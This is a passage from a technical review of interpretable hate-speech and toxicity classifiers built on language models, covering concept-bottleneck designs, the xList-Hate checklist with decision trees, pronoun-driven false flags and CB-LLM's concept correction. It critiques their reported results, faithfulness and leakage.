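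Ludan and colleagues tested the system on 12 data sets, most with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. On hate speech, where the task was to predict a continuous score, the system's mean squared error was 1.18, compared with 1.08 for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 1.67 for GPT-4 with up to ten examples in its prompt. On fake news, the system was 75.5% accurate, compared with 95.0% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. These language models are now obsolete and the test sets were small, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between tasks may still apply to newer models. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into separate judgments, whereas in news one judgment can depend on another, as when the truth of a claim depends on when somebody made it.

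### What people found when they checked

Three of the researchers judged the concepts for six of the data sets. They found that 25% were redundant and 15% had what they call leakage, meaning that the concept itself performs the labelling task. "Overall restaurant quality" is an example when the label is a star rating. This differs from leakage through soft scores, where the extra information is not part of the concept's meaning. A score for "overall restaurant quality" may be accurate, but it explains almost nothing about the rating. In moderation, the equivalent would be telling a user that the site removed a comment as hateful because GPT-4 found it hateful.

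The loop keeps any concept that improves the predictions, including concepts like these. Ludan and colleagues ran it five times on the same restaurant reviews, and the two most accurate models both contained such concepts. Most of the faults in the hate-speech concepts were redundancy, which is a milder problem.

The researchers also had students answer the concept questions for two data sets and compared their answers with GPT-4's. For the median concept, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the students 89% of the time on restaurant reviews and 55% of the time on fake news. One cause of the low agreement on fake news was the concept "fact checking", where GPT-4 asserted that a text could be fact-checked although it had no outside sources to consult. The researchers did not make this comparison for hate speech, and the two results differ too much for either to be used as an estimate of agreement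 there.

### Turning adjectives into scores

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević et al., 2025) presents the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, designed for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hateful comments). Its concepts are about 240 adjectives, including "insulting", "sexist", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". The researchers collected them from the literature on hate and counter speech and worked with social scientists to extend the list. They argue that people can easily judge whether an adjective fits a text, whereas earlier systems mixed topics, targets and linguistic patterns in a single list. The adjectives also include "hateful" and "offensive", which are close to being labels themselves.

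For each adjective, the program asks Llama, an open language model, whether the adjective describes the text. It could record the answer as yes or no, but a language model generates its answers by random sampling, so the same question might get "yes" today and "no" tomorrow. The program therefore reads the probabilities from which the model would sample. Before generating anything, Llama assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come first in its answer. The score is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes":

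score(adjective, text) ≈ Σ P(token | prompt), summed over the variants of "yes"

If the probabilities are 0.48 for "Yes", 0.09 for "yes" and 0.04 for "YES", the score is their sum, 0.61. The same model will produce the same score again if given the same prompt.

This leaves out affirmative answers that begin in some other way. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3, "no" has 0.1 and the remaining 0.6 belongs to openings such as "The text", the score is 0.3 even though "yes" is three times as likely as "no". Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues leave these answers out because they assume the full probability is proportional to the part they count. They found that asking for short answers made little difference to the scores, which suggests this problem is small in practice.

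A repeatable score can still be wrong, and it can change with the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried eight personas, such as "You are a linguist", and a prompt with no persona. The scores correlated at about 0.9 on average and never below 0.71. Then they added a definition of each adjective to the prompt. The new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on GermEval, a set of German social media posts, and 0.59 on a set of YouTube comments. But the classifier's F1 on GermEval hardly changed, from 0.781 to 0.778, so we can't tell from F1 which set of scores better reflects what "insulting" means. That would require people's judgments of the adjectives.

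### The relevance gate and the sparsity penalty

The label predictor has two parts. The first is a relevance gate, which multiplies each adjective's score by a number between 0 and 1. If v is the list of scores, the gated list is

z = sigmoid(Wv) ⊙ v

where W is a table of learned weights, sigmoid is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The second part is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which turns z into a probability for each label.

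With only three adjectives, a comment might score 0.8 on "insulting", 0.6 on "sexist" and 0.3 on "conciliatory". If the gate's weights for "insulting" are 1, 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 1.7. The logistic function turns this into 0.85, and multiplying the score of 0.8 by this gives "insulting" a gated value of 0.68. If a moderator decides that the comment isn't sexist and sets that score to 0, the weighted sum falls to 0.5 and the gated value of "insulting" falls to 0.50, although its score is still 0.8.

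The researchers also tried a penalty meant to make each adjective matter for only one class. During training, they averaged each adjective's gated values within each class, multiplied the averages for each pair of classes and added up the products. An adjective that averages 0.6 for hate speech and 0.5 for neutral comments adds 0.30 to the penalty for that pair, while one that averages 0.6 and 0.05 adds 0.03. With the penalty, counter speech and neutral comments shared four of their top eight adjectives instead of six, and the average F1 fell by about one point.

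Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues call the resulting classifier fully transparent. It is small, with about 76,000 trainable parameters, but a gate for 240 adjectives needs nearly 58,000 weights, which a person can't read as they could a list of 30 coefficients. The model's explanations are the adjectives with the highest gated values. A high value doesn't show which label the adjective favoured, or by how much, because the hidden layer after the gate can give the adjective a positive, negative or negligible effect. The penalty shortens the list of adjectives with high values, but the hidden layer can still give large weights to adjectives with low values.

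### Results on five data sets

The researchers report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of all the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The table gives the results with scores from Llama 3.1. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller "base" version and a larger version of XLM-RoBERTa, a conventional text classifier, on each data set.

| Data set and task | Best published result | Adjectives only | Adjectives plus embeddings | XLM-RoBERTa base | XLM-RoBERTa large |
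|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval: offensive or other | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| ELF22: overt or covert trolling | 0.640 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.645 | 0.680 |
| HS-CS: hate, neutral or counter-hate | 0.610 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.524 | 0.572 |
| CONAN: seven types of reply to hate speech | 0.620 | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.746 |
| TSNH: counter speech or not | 0.717 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.747 | 0.781 |
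| Average | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.678 | 0.713 |

The adjective model averages about 0.69 and beats the best published result the researchers found on four of the five datasets. The exception is HS-CS, the only dataset with a class called hate speech. The larger XLM-RoBERTa does better than the adjective model on three datasets and worse on two. A bottleneck can therefore be competitive on these tasks, but the results don't show that it is better at detecting hate speech specifically.

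The choice of adjectives seems to matter surprisingly little. GPT-4o generated a different list of 321 adjectives, which contained only 24% of the experts' adjectives even when synonyms counted as matches. With this list, the model reached an F1 of 0.778 on GermEval and 0.720 on TSNH, just below the original scores. The researchers see this as a sign that the method will transfer easily to new domains. It also means that the F1 is weak evidence that any particular list describes what makes a comment offensive.

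### One explanation in detail

One published example is a Reddit reply containing only an insult based on a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. It answers a crude taunt about other users' sexual inexperience. The model correctly labels the reply as hate speech, and its top ten adjectives are "hurtful", "gender discriminatory", "inappropriate", "unacceptable", "exclusionary", "hostile", "disrespectful", "abusive", "insensitive" and "sexist".

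Most of these adjectives fit, but they are general enough to fit almost any abusive reply. The two specific ones, "gender discriminatory" and "sexist", are wrong. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues point out that they describe the earlier comment, although the prompt asked only about the reply. They add that this sensitivity to context could be useful for classifying whole conversations. For a moderator it is a serious fault, because the site would be accusing the user of sexism for what somebody else wrote. The list of concepts includes "anti-disabled", which would have identified the actual problem, but it is not among the top ten.

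Correcting the two wrong scores might not change much. In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the values of one adjective at a time across all the texts in GermEval and TSNH. F1 hardly changed for most adjectives, and the largest change was a drop of 0.037 for "insulting" on GermEval. The list includes "hostile", "abusive" and "disrespectful", so removing one adjective usually leaves others that provide similar information. "Exclusionary" appears in the top ten for the hateful reply and also for the examples of counter speech and neutral speech, so a reader can't tell from its presence which label it supported.

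The same research group built a version for detecting sexism and entered it in an international competition (Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues, 2025, *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*). In one Spanish post that the model classified correctly, the writer states that there is a significant gender gap in their province. The label is "reported", which is for posts that report sexism without expressing it. However, the top adjectives include "victim-blaming" and "patriarchal", which might describe the reported situation but don't accurately describe the post.

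### Adding embeddings

The fused version of the hate-speech model also gives the label predictor an embedding, a list of numbers from XLM-RoBERTa that represents the whole text. The average F1 rises from 0.685 to 0.696, a relative gain of 1.6%, though the paper's abstract reports 1.8%. The researchers infer that the adjectives already capture most of the useful information in the text.

The results for individual data sets don't support such a general conclusion. The fused model gains 8.4 points on CONAN and 2.4 on TSNH, and loses between 0.8 and 3.0 on the other three. Without CONAN, its average would be slightly lower than that of the adjectives alone. The task in CONAN is to classify replies by strategy, such as using facts, humour or a question, and adjectives evidently miss much of what distinguishes these strategies. An ideal classifier could ignore an unhelpful embedding, so the losses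 reflect the difficulty of training the larger model and are not evidence that the adjectives are complete. The gain is at best a lower bound on what the adjectives leave out.

The adjectives left out more information in the sexism competition. In the evaluation with a single correct label per post, the adjective model ranked 105th at identifying sexism in English and Spanish, the fused version 21st and a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa 18th. The comparison isn't quite fair to the adjective model, because XLM-RoBERTa had extra training data from earlier years and the fused version's prompts included details about the annotators. The list of 132 adjectives also came from a language model, and included "sexist" itself. But the size of the gap suggests that an adjective list that is nearly sufficient for one task can be far from sufficient for another.

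Whatever it does for accuracy, the embedding is a bypass. The fused model computes

ŷ = softmax(MLP(W′z ∥ e))

where e is the embedding, W′ rescales the gated adjectives, ∥ joins the two lists, MLP is the small neural network and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. If a moderator set every adjective to 0, e would still be there and the model would still predict a label from it. In the extreme case, training could shrink W′ to zero. The program could then go on displaying ten adjectives beside each decision although none of them had any influence on it.

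That extreme probably didn't occur, because the fused model does better than XLM-RoBERTa base alone on four of the five data sets. The exception is CONAN, where the embedding classifier scores 0.729 by itself, the adjectives 0.630 and the combination 0.714. CONAN accounts for the average gain, but the adjectives seem to contribute nothing beyond the embedding there, and a list of adjectives is least likely to explain the decision. Researchers could measure the adjectives' influence directly by setting all their scores to zero and counting how many labels change.

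Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues nonetheless describe both versions of their sexism model as highly interpretable. However, *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper about image classifiers, warns that such bypasses make explanations unfaithful.

### Where the opacity goes

In both a Text Bottleneck Model and the adjective model without its embedding, the label depends on the text only through the scores, so both pass one test for a faithful explanation.

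But this doesn't explain how Llama 3.1 turns a comment into a list of adjective scores, the step that takes up nearly all of the computation. This version of Llama has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the classifier that uses the scores. The design makes the last step easier to inspect by moving the difficult part, understanding the comment, into a model as opaque as any other large language model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about concept explanations in general.

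Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues accept this when they write that their research "does not solve the lack of transparency of LLMs". They also say that their method enables more faithful reasoning, but this is true only of the step after the scores. They criticise language models' written explanations as possibly unfaithful, and that doubt applies equally to a model's "yes" about an adjective.

Llama might respond mainly to how unpleasant a comment is and lean towards "yes" for every negative adjective. People who rate several traits make a similar mistake, called a halo effect, when their overall impression affects each rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in language models that graded essays, though its size varied widely between models. In the adjective model's first proof of concept, on 100 offensive posts, adjectives for hate speech scored much higher on average than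 adjectives for counter speech. This can't rule out a halo effect, because a single measure of unpleasantness would produce the same result.

Some evidence suggests that the scores contain more than that. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 directly to sort the HS-CS comments into hate speech, counter speech and neither, its F1 was 0.27, below the 0.35 expected from random guessing. A classifier trained on its adjective scores reached 0.58. The adjectives may divide a hard question into easier ones, as intended. Alternatively, 240 soft scores may carry enough information about Llama's internal state for a trained classifier to predict the label whatever the adjectives mean, much as Schmalwasser and colleagues found with random scores for images. Repeating the experiment with irrelevant adjectives, such as "wooden" and "triangular", would help to distinguish between these explanations.

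### How far checking the scores can go

Supporters of the design can reply that nobody needs to understand Llama to check its answers. A moderator can judge whether a comment is sexist, but not whether the 300th number in an embedding is correct. This is a real advantage. Ludan and colleagues' comparison with students exposed the faulty "fact checking" concept without anyone looking inside GPT-4, and reading one Reddit reply is enough to see that "sexist" is wrong.

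There is little evidence that the adjective scores would pass such a check. Fifteen colleagues of the researchers rated the top five adjectives for replies from CONAN. They marked 42% as relevant, 30% as possibly relevant and 28% as irrelevant. They marked 62% as relevant for replies that used facts, but only 25% for replies that asked a question. The raters could see the predicted class, so they may have judged whether an adjective suited the class rather than whether it was true of the text. They also saw only the top five adjectives, so they couldn't notice if an important one was missing, as "anti-disabled" was from the Reddit example.

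A better check would have people judge whether each adjective applies to each comment in a sample, without seeing the scores or the label. For 200 comments and 240 adjectives, they would need to make 48,000 judgments, and they would probably disagree about "rough" or "impious". A list of ten concrete concepts would need only 2,000 judgments. The reply is therefore much stronger for short lists than for long ones.

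Even a score that always matches people's ratings may respond to the wrong feature of the text. Reviewers can test for this without examining the model's internals by keeping the insult in a comment and changing the group it mentions or the writer's dialect. If the "insulting" score changes, it depends on something other than how insulting the comment is. If the score stays the same, they have ruled out one wrong reason for that comment's score, but they can't rule out reasons they don't think to test.

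## xList-Hate: ten yes-or-no questions and a decision tree

A list of 240 adjectives is too long for people to check on many comments, but a list of ten questions isn't. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, compared how ten organisations define hate speech, including the United Nations, the Council of Europe, Meta and TikTok. The definitions set different thresholds, but they broadly agree that hate speech is hostility towards people because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The researchers turned the recurring elements into ten questions, which are shortened here:

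1. Does the text target people because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory or insulting towards them for that reason?
3. Does it use slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise a group or demonise it as a threat?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems, or accuse it of wrongdoing because of its identity?
6. Does it encourage excluding a group or denying it equal rights?
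7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to commit violence against a group?
9. Does the writer seem to endorse the hateful message, as opposed to quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity?

The program asks a language model each question in a separate request, along with a note on what the question covers and some worked examples. The model writes a short justification and then "Yes" or "No". If it refuses or its answer is unreadable, the program chooses whichever of the two words the model gives a higher probability of coming next. This produces ten binary scores, with 1,024 possible combinations.

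A decision tree turns these answers into a label. It starts with one question, and each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, called a leaf. A standard algorithm uses labelled comments to choose the order of the questions, and each leaf predicts whichever label is more common among the training comments that reach it. Girón and colleagues let the tree learn its rule because data sets define hate speech differently, which a fixed rule such as "never hateful unless the answer to question 1 is yes" would not account for. Every leaf must hold at least 1% of the training data, so a tree can't have more than 100 leaves.

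### One comment through the tree

In one published example, a commenter writes about first learning that women "ain't shit". Mistral 24B, a language model with 24 billion parameters, answered the questions. It answered yes to question 3, where the tree starts, calling the phrase an epithet. It answered yes to question 9 because the writer was stating their own belief. It then answered no to question 7, yes to question 4 and no to question 5. This path led to a leaf where about 60% of the training comments were hateful, so the system labelled the comment hateful.

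This explanation is more usable than a list of the highest-scoring adjectives. Five answers determined the label, and the other five had no influence. A moderator who disagrees with an answer can follow the other branch and see whether the label changes. The design has no bypass, because the label depends on the text only through the ten answers.

The path also makes a doubtful answer easy to spot. In the prompts' worked example "men are trash", the word "trash" is annotated as an insult, not a slur or epithet. By that standard, "ain't shit" isn't an epithet either, though question 3 also covers stereotypes, so a yes might still be defensible. A no to question 3 would have sent the comment into the other half of the tree, where question 7 comes next.

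A rule can be visible without being sensible. Another comment got the same first four answers, plus a yes to questions 5 and 6. According to the model, it also blamed a group and called for its exclusion, yet it reached a leaf with a hateful share of only 57%. The algorithm selects splits that separate the labels in its training data, and it isn't required to treat another yes as evidence of hatefulness.

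### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

Girón and colleagues tested eight language models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained decision trees on three data sets: Measuring Hate Speech, a large collection of social media comments; HateXplain, which contains social media posts; and posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They used two more data sets only for testing: ETHOS, which is small, and HateCheck, a suite of constructed test cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

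The paper first compares the checklist with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the same model directly whether a text is hate speech. For each test set, it averages the results of trees trained on other data. The checklist did better in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and data set. With Mistral 24B, AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain and from 0.686 to 0.796 on Measuring Hate Speech. However, the checklist prompts contained worked examples and the trees had learned from labelled comments, while the direct question had neither. Dividing the task into ten parts may therefore explain only some of the gain. Giving the direct question the same examples would help show how much.

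The second comparison is with fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself on the labels. The table shows the results for Mistral 24B. "Other data" is the average over the four data sets that the classifier wasn't trained on. The last column shows how many of the eight models did better on other data with the checklist.

| Training data | Checklist, same data | Fine-tuned, same data | Checklist, other data | Fine-tuned, other data | Checklist better on other data |
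|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0 of 8 models |
| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.658 | 5 of 8 models |
| Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 | 3 of 8 models |

Fine-tuning did better than the checklist on unfamiliar data in 16 of the 24 comparisons, including all eight that used Measuring Hate Speech, the largest training set. The checklist's biggest lead, 0.901 against 0.658, may be largely due to one bad training run, since the other seven fine-tuned models scored between 0.788 and 0.884 on the same test.

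Girón and colleagues nonetheless claim that the checklist consistently improves robustness across data sets. They use relative AUC, which is a classifier's AUC on new data divided by its AUC on the data it was trained for. A classifier can therefore score well by doing badly on its original data. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller and older kind of text model, has the highest relative AUC averaged over the new data sets, at 194%. Its AUC was 0.149 on HateXplain, the data it was trained for, and averaged 0.288 elsewhere, so it ranked texts worse than chance everywhere. Absolute AUC is more useful to a site that wants to find hateful comments in new data, and by that measure the checklist is competitive with fine-tuning but not generally better.

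### Why explicit criteria might transfer

There are still good reasons to expect a checklist to work on new data. A fine-tuned model can learn that a certain word is usually labelled "hateful" in one collection, and this association may not hold in the next. The decision tree receives only the language model's yes-or-no answers, which don't depend on the training labels. It can learn that one set of annotators counted dehumanising language as hateful and ignored milder insults, but it can't learn that they disliked a particular hashtag.

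Part of this advantage may come from the small number of inputs. Any tree with ten yes-or-no inputs and at most 100 leaves has little room to memorise quirks, whatever the inputs mean. Replacing some of the criteria with unrelated questions would show how much of the transfer depends on the criteria themselves.

The researchers also argue that the checklist is robust to errors in the labels, and they discuss five comments on which it and a fine-tuned model disagreed. The checklist's label matched the data set's on two of them, and the researchers side with the checklist on the other three. Five selected cases can illustrate how errors arise but can't show which system is right more often. The researchers could have tested the claim by adding wrong labels to the training data and measuring how much each system's performance dropped.

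The individual cases are also less clear than Girón and colleagues suggest. One comment uses a form of the n-word and calls the people it refers to dirty. The data set labels the comment not hateful, which they call a clear error. But its grammar suggests African American English, in which some speakers use that word for people in general, and the annotators may have read it that way. The model recognised a second comment, a song lyric, as a quotation, and the system labelled it not hateful. The researchers count this as a success for question 9, but the leaf it reached had a majority of only 51%. For a third comment, a threatening insult aimed at one person, they blame a "positive annotation", but their table lists the comment as not hateful.

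### One impression behind ten answers

Five answers on a path might all reflect one overall impression that the comment is nasty, rather than separate findings (a halo effect). Asking each question in a separate request is a standard precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has language models judge one criterion at a time for this reason, and Girón and colleagues say that doing so keeps a strong signal on one question from influencing the others.

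Separate requests prevent one answer from influencing another, but the model's overall impression of the comment can still affect all ten. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, six inexpensive models graded essays on five criteria, either all at once or in separate requests. The study measured halo as the correlation that remained among the five scores after accounting for the quality of the essay. Separate requests cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, leaving about half of the effect in place. The study also found no credible evidence that language models show more halo than trained human graders, so replacing the model with people would not obviously solve the problem.

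The wording of the prompts may lead the model to base its ten answers on a shared impression of whether the text is hateful. Every prompt begins by telling the model that it is an expert in hate speech detection. The note for question 3 adds that slurs are strong indicators of hate speech, and question 9 presupposes a "hateful message". Girón and colleagues nevertheless write that the prompts neither mention nor imply the final label. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates the similar problem of whether the text of a grading rubric carries signals about the verdict regardless of the response being graded. Developers could test the effect of the prompts' wording by rewriting all ten in neutral terms and seeing which answers change.

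The trees offer ambiguous evidence. They relied mostly on questions 4, 7, 3, 9 and 8, and little on question 1, which asks about the defining feature of hate speech. The researchers explain that dehumanising or threatening language already presupposes a target. This is only partly true, because questions 4 and 7 ask about "some group", and one of the researchers' worked examples is a death threat against people who voted for a policy. A halo effect would also make some questions redundant, since a second answer based on the same overall impression adds no information to a tree.

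In the most extreme version of the worry, the model has a single scale of nastiness and a different threshold for each question. It might answer yes to "insult" at a low level and to "call for violence" only near the top. The ten answers would then always turn to yes in the same order, and only 11 of the 1,024 patterns could occur. Two of the published cases count against this. The comment about women got a yes to question 3 (slurs) and a no to question 7 (threats), and the threatening insult got the reverse. A single scale with fixed thresholds can't produce both patterns, although an occasional random error could. The remaining possibility is a partial halo, where the model responds to each criterion but a hostile tone pushes every answer towards yes.

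Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the ten questions that people had answered for Measuring Hate Speech. The models ranked the comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.92. However, they set the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide further apart than people did, which suggests that they had stricter thresholds for the severe items. The models evidently didn't treat the questions as synonyms, but they may still have formed a single impression of how hateful each comment was and applied a different threshold for each question. The statistical method can't rule this out because it places all ten questions on one scale of hatefulness.

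### Changing one criterion at a time

The correlation between answers can't settle this, because the criteria really do occur together. For example, most comments that dehumanise a group also insult it. A better test is to edit a comment so that only one criterion changes.

A comment might tell landlords never to rent to a certain group and call the group by a slur. The correct answers are yes to question 3 (slurs) and question 6 (exclusion), and no to question 7 (threats). If the group's ordinary name replaces the slur, the answer to question 3 should become no and the other two should stay the same. If the comment keeps the slur but says only that the writer once rented to a member of the group, the answer to question 6 should become no and the answer to question 3 should stay yes. A model with a strong halo might answer yes to question 7 only for the versions with the slur, or still answer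 yes to question 3 after the slur is removed.

With a few hundred such pairs, developers could report how often the answer to the edited criterion changes and how often the other answers change with it. The second figure measures the halo, provided that people have confirmed that the other criteria stayed the same. They may not have, since replacing a slur may properly change the answer to question 10, about how a member of the group would feel. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses small edits to test language models as judges of scientific claims and other texts, and its three annotators disagreed about a similar issue. One often thought that naming something more precisely changed what a sentence claimed, and the other two almost never did.

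Girón and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, and there doesn't seem to be a published one for any other hate-speech checklist. They used HateCheck, which contains suitable material such as sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, but they scored only the final label.

The checklist experiments could also have compared Mistral's answers with people's, without any new annotation. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes how the Measuring Hate Speech score combines ratings of ten components. These include dehumanisation and violence, which closely match questions 4 and 7. The experiments use only the final hateful-or-not label, so they don't show how often Mistral agrees with people on either question.

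### The word "you"

One feature that pushes language models towards the label "toxic" is now well documented. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven language models with human raters on comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all 1.25 million comments in reply threads, and most of the others labelled a 5% sample. The Claude models were given the same question and definitions as the raters. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so, as they did for 7.6% of comments.

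Agreement was low, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.21 to 0.33 across the models (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In the sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others. Because toxic comments are rare, nearly four in five of its flags were on comments that most raters had not called toxic.

These errors were more common in comments that used "you" or a form of it, such as "your". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no such word and 51% of those with four or more. An individual human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

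Comments that say "you" might also be ruder in ways that raters miss. To test this, Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. In clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread, replacing "you" with "they" cut the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. In similar replies that contained "they" and no "you", the opposite change raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. The pattern was just as strong among comments that no rater had called toxic or marked as insulting. The swaps are much better evidence than a correlation, because they changed almost nothing else about the comments.

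Better instructions didn't solve the problem. Deeper replies contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising with depth. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false trend steeper, and so did giving it more time to reason. High agreement with human raters doesn't prevent this distortion either. When Haiku rated toxicity from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the raters did, it agreed with them more than Gemma did, but its trend was more distorted.

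### What this means for the checklist

Narrower questions seem to help, which supports using a checklist. On four discussion forums, Yue and Vance compared the general toxicity question with each forum's own question, about hate speech, abuse or personal attacks. Haiku flagged acceptable comments more often if they contained "you", by 11 to 28 percentage points with the toxicity question and 3 to 8 points with the specific ones. Some of this difference is legitimate, since a non-hateful insult can still be toxic, but the remaining gap is not.

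Compressed versions of two models from the news study, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, also answered the xList-Hate questions. In the news study, when the models flagged as many comments as the raters did, Gemma flagged non-toxic comments with four or more uses of "you" 3.6 times as often as those with none, and Llama did so 5.0 times as often. Nobody has measured whether the ten questions produce the same error. It seems more likely for question 10, about feeling attacked, than for question 3, about slurs.

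The error would matter most if it affected several answers at once. Suppose a model wrongly answers yes to each of questions 3, 4 and 9 for 10% of harmless comments. If the mistakes are independent, all three answers are wrong for only one harmless comment in 1,000, so requiring three yeses is good protection. If the mistakes all come from the same impression of the comment, all three answers are wrong for one in ten. The second and third yes then add no protection, even though the moderator sees three reasons, each with its own justification.

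Developers can test for this error with a short script that replaces "you" with "they" and asks the ten questions again. None of the questions is about grammatical person, so all ten answers should stay the same if the edit preserves the meaning. If the answers to questions 3, 4 and 9 change together, the original path through the tree included the same mistake three times.

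## CB-LLM: a concept layer trained inside a language model

Asking a language model ten questions about a comment takes ten requests, and asking about 240 adjectives takes 240. Developers can avoid making this many requests by training a smaller network to produce all the concept scores in a single pass over the text. The network has to learn from examples that already have concept scores, so the meaning of its scores depends on who or what scored those examples.

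*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes C3M, an early system of this kind for restaurant and film reviews. People annotated a few concepts, such as "food" and "service", as positive, negative or unknown. ChatGPT proposed more concepts and annotated the remaining reviews, with some errors. For restaurant reviews, training on its labels together with the human ones reduced the concept accuracy of a network based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, from 93.7% to 89.6%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when Tan and colleagues trained on blends, each of which averages the internal representations, concept values and labels of two reviews. They also trained the concepts and the label jointly, which they think works well because it aligns the concept scores better with the labels. Better alignment helps accuracy, but leakage would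 also produce it.

Sun and colleagues' CB-LLM needs no human annotation of individual texts. They tested it on film reviews (SST2) and Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative; news stories (AG News), labelled with one of four topics; and short encyclopedia entries (DBpedia), labelled with one of 14 categories. None of these texts are sensitive, but the method would work the same way on comments labelled hateful or harmless.

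### The five training steps

The researchers first generate concepts by giving ChatGPT four examples of features that often occur in one class, such as "overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews, and asking for many more. They repeat this for every class and combine the lists, which gives 248 concepts for Yelp and 476 for DBpedia. They also record which class each concept came from.

Next, the program scores every training text on every concept. It uses a sentence embedding model, which gives texts with related content similar embeddings. If E(x) is the embedding of text x and E(cⱼ) the embedding of the name of concept j, the score is their dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results:

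sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x)

This takes much less compute than asking a language model about every pair of text and concept, which would require about 267 million requests for DBpedia's 560,000 training texts. The embedding model processes each text and each concept name only once, about 560,000 runs in all, which took 1.7 hours. Llama 3 needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of the texts. However, the score measures how closely a text is related to a concept, which doesn't always show whether the concept is present. A review complaining that the food had no flavour is about flavour, so it may well score high on "amazing flavors".

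The third step, "automatic concept correction", is meant to fix such errors. It replaces each score with a training target tⱼ(x), where y is the text's true label:

tⱼ(x) = sⱼ(x) if sⱼ(x) > 0 and concept j came from the list for class y

tⱼ(x) = 0 otherwise

In the fourth step, the researchers add a concept layer to a pretrained language model, RoBERTa-base in the main experiments. The layer has one output neuron for each concept. Training adjusts both RoBERTa and the new layer so that the outputs g(x) resemble the targets t(x), as measured by a similarity function. After training, the system no longer needs ChatGPT or the embedding model.

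The last step fits the label predictor. It first sets any negative neuron output to zero, because a negative value for "overpriced" might mean either that the text doesn't mention price or that it calls the place cheap. With a(x) for the remaining values, the prediction is

ŷ = softmax(W a(x) + b)

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights:

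λ [ α‖W‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖W‖₂² ], with λ = 0.0007 and α = 0.99

‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖W‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The ‖W‖₁ term pushes many weights to exactly zero, so fewer concepts affect each class. An explanation lists the five concepts that contributed most to the predicted class.

The classifier is therefore a strict bottleneck. The correction in the third step already uses the label, so the training differs from ordinary sequential training, in which only the label predictor learns from labels.

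### What the correction does to the concepts

Suppose a reviewer loved the lobster and the large portions but thought the meal cost far too much, and gave the restaurant one star. The table uses invented similarity scores to show the targets for this review and for the same text with a five-star rating.

| Concept | Class it came from | Similarity score | Target with a negative label | Target with a positive label |
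|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavors | Positive | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Generous portion sizes | Positive | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rude staff | Negative | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The review praises the flavours, but its negative label sets the training target for "amazing flavors" to zero. A positive label would instead set the target for "overpriced" to zero, even though the reviewer complains about the price. The targets therefore depend on the label and not only on which concepts the text contains.

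The targets alone reveal the label, because only concepts from the true class have non-zero values, unless the text has no positive similarity to any concept on that class's list. A network that learned these targets perfectly would therefore have learned to classify the reviews before the label predictor received any scores.

A network sees only the text when it is in use, so it has to estimate the label. If training minimised the squared error, the best output for concept j would be the average target for texts like x:

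max(sⱼ(x), 0) × P(y = the class of concept j | x)

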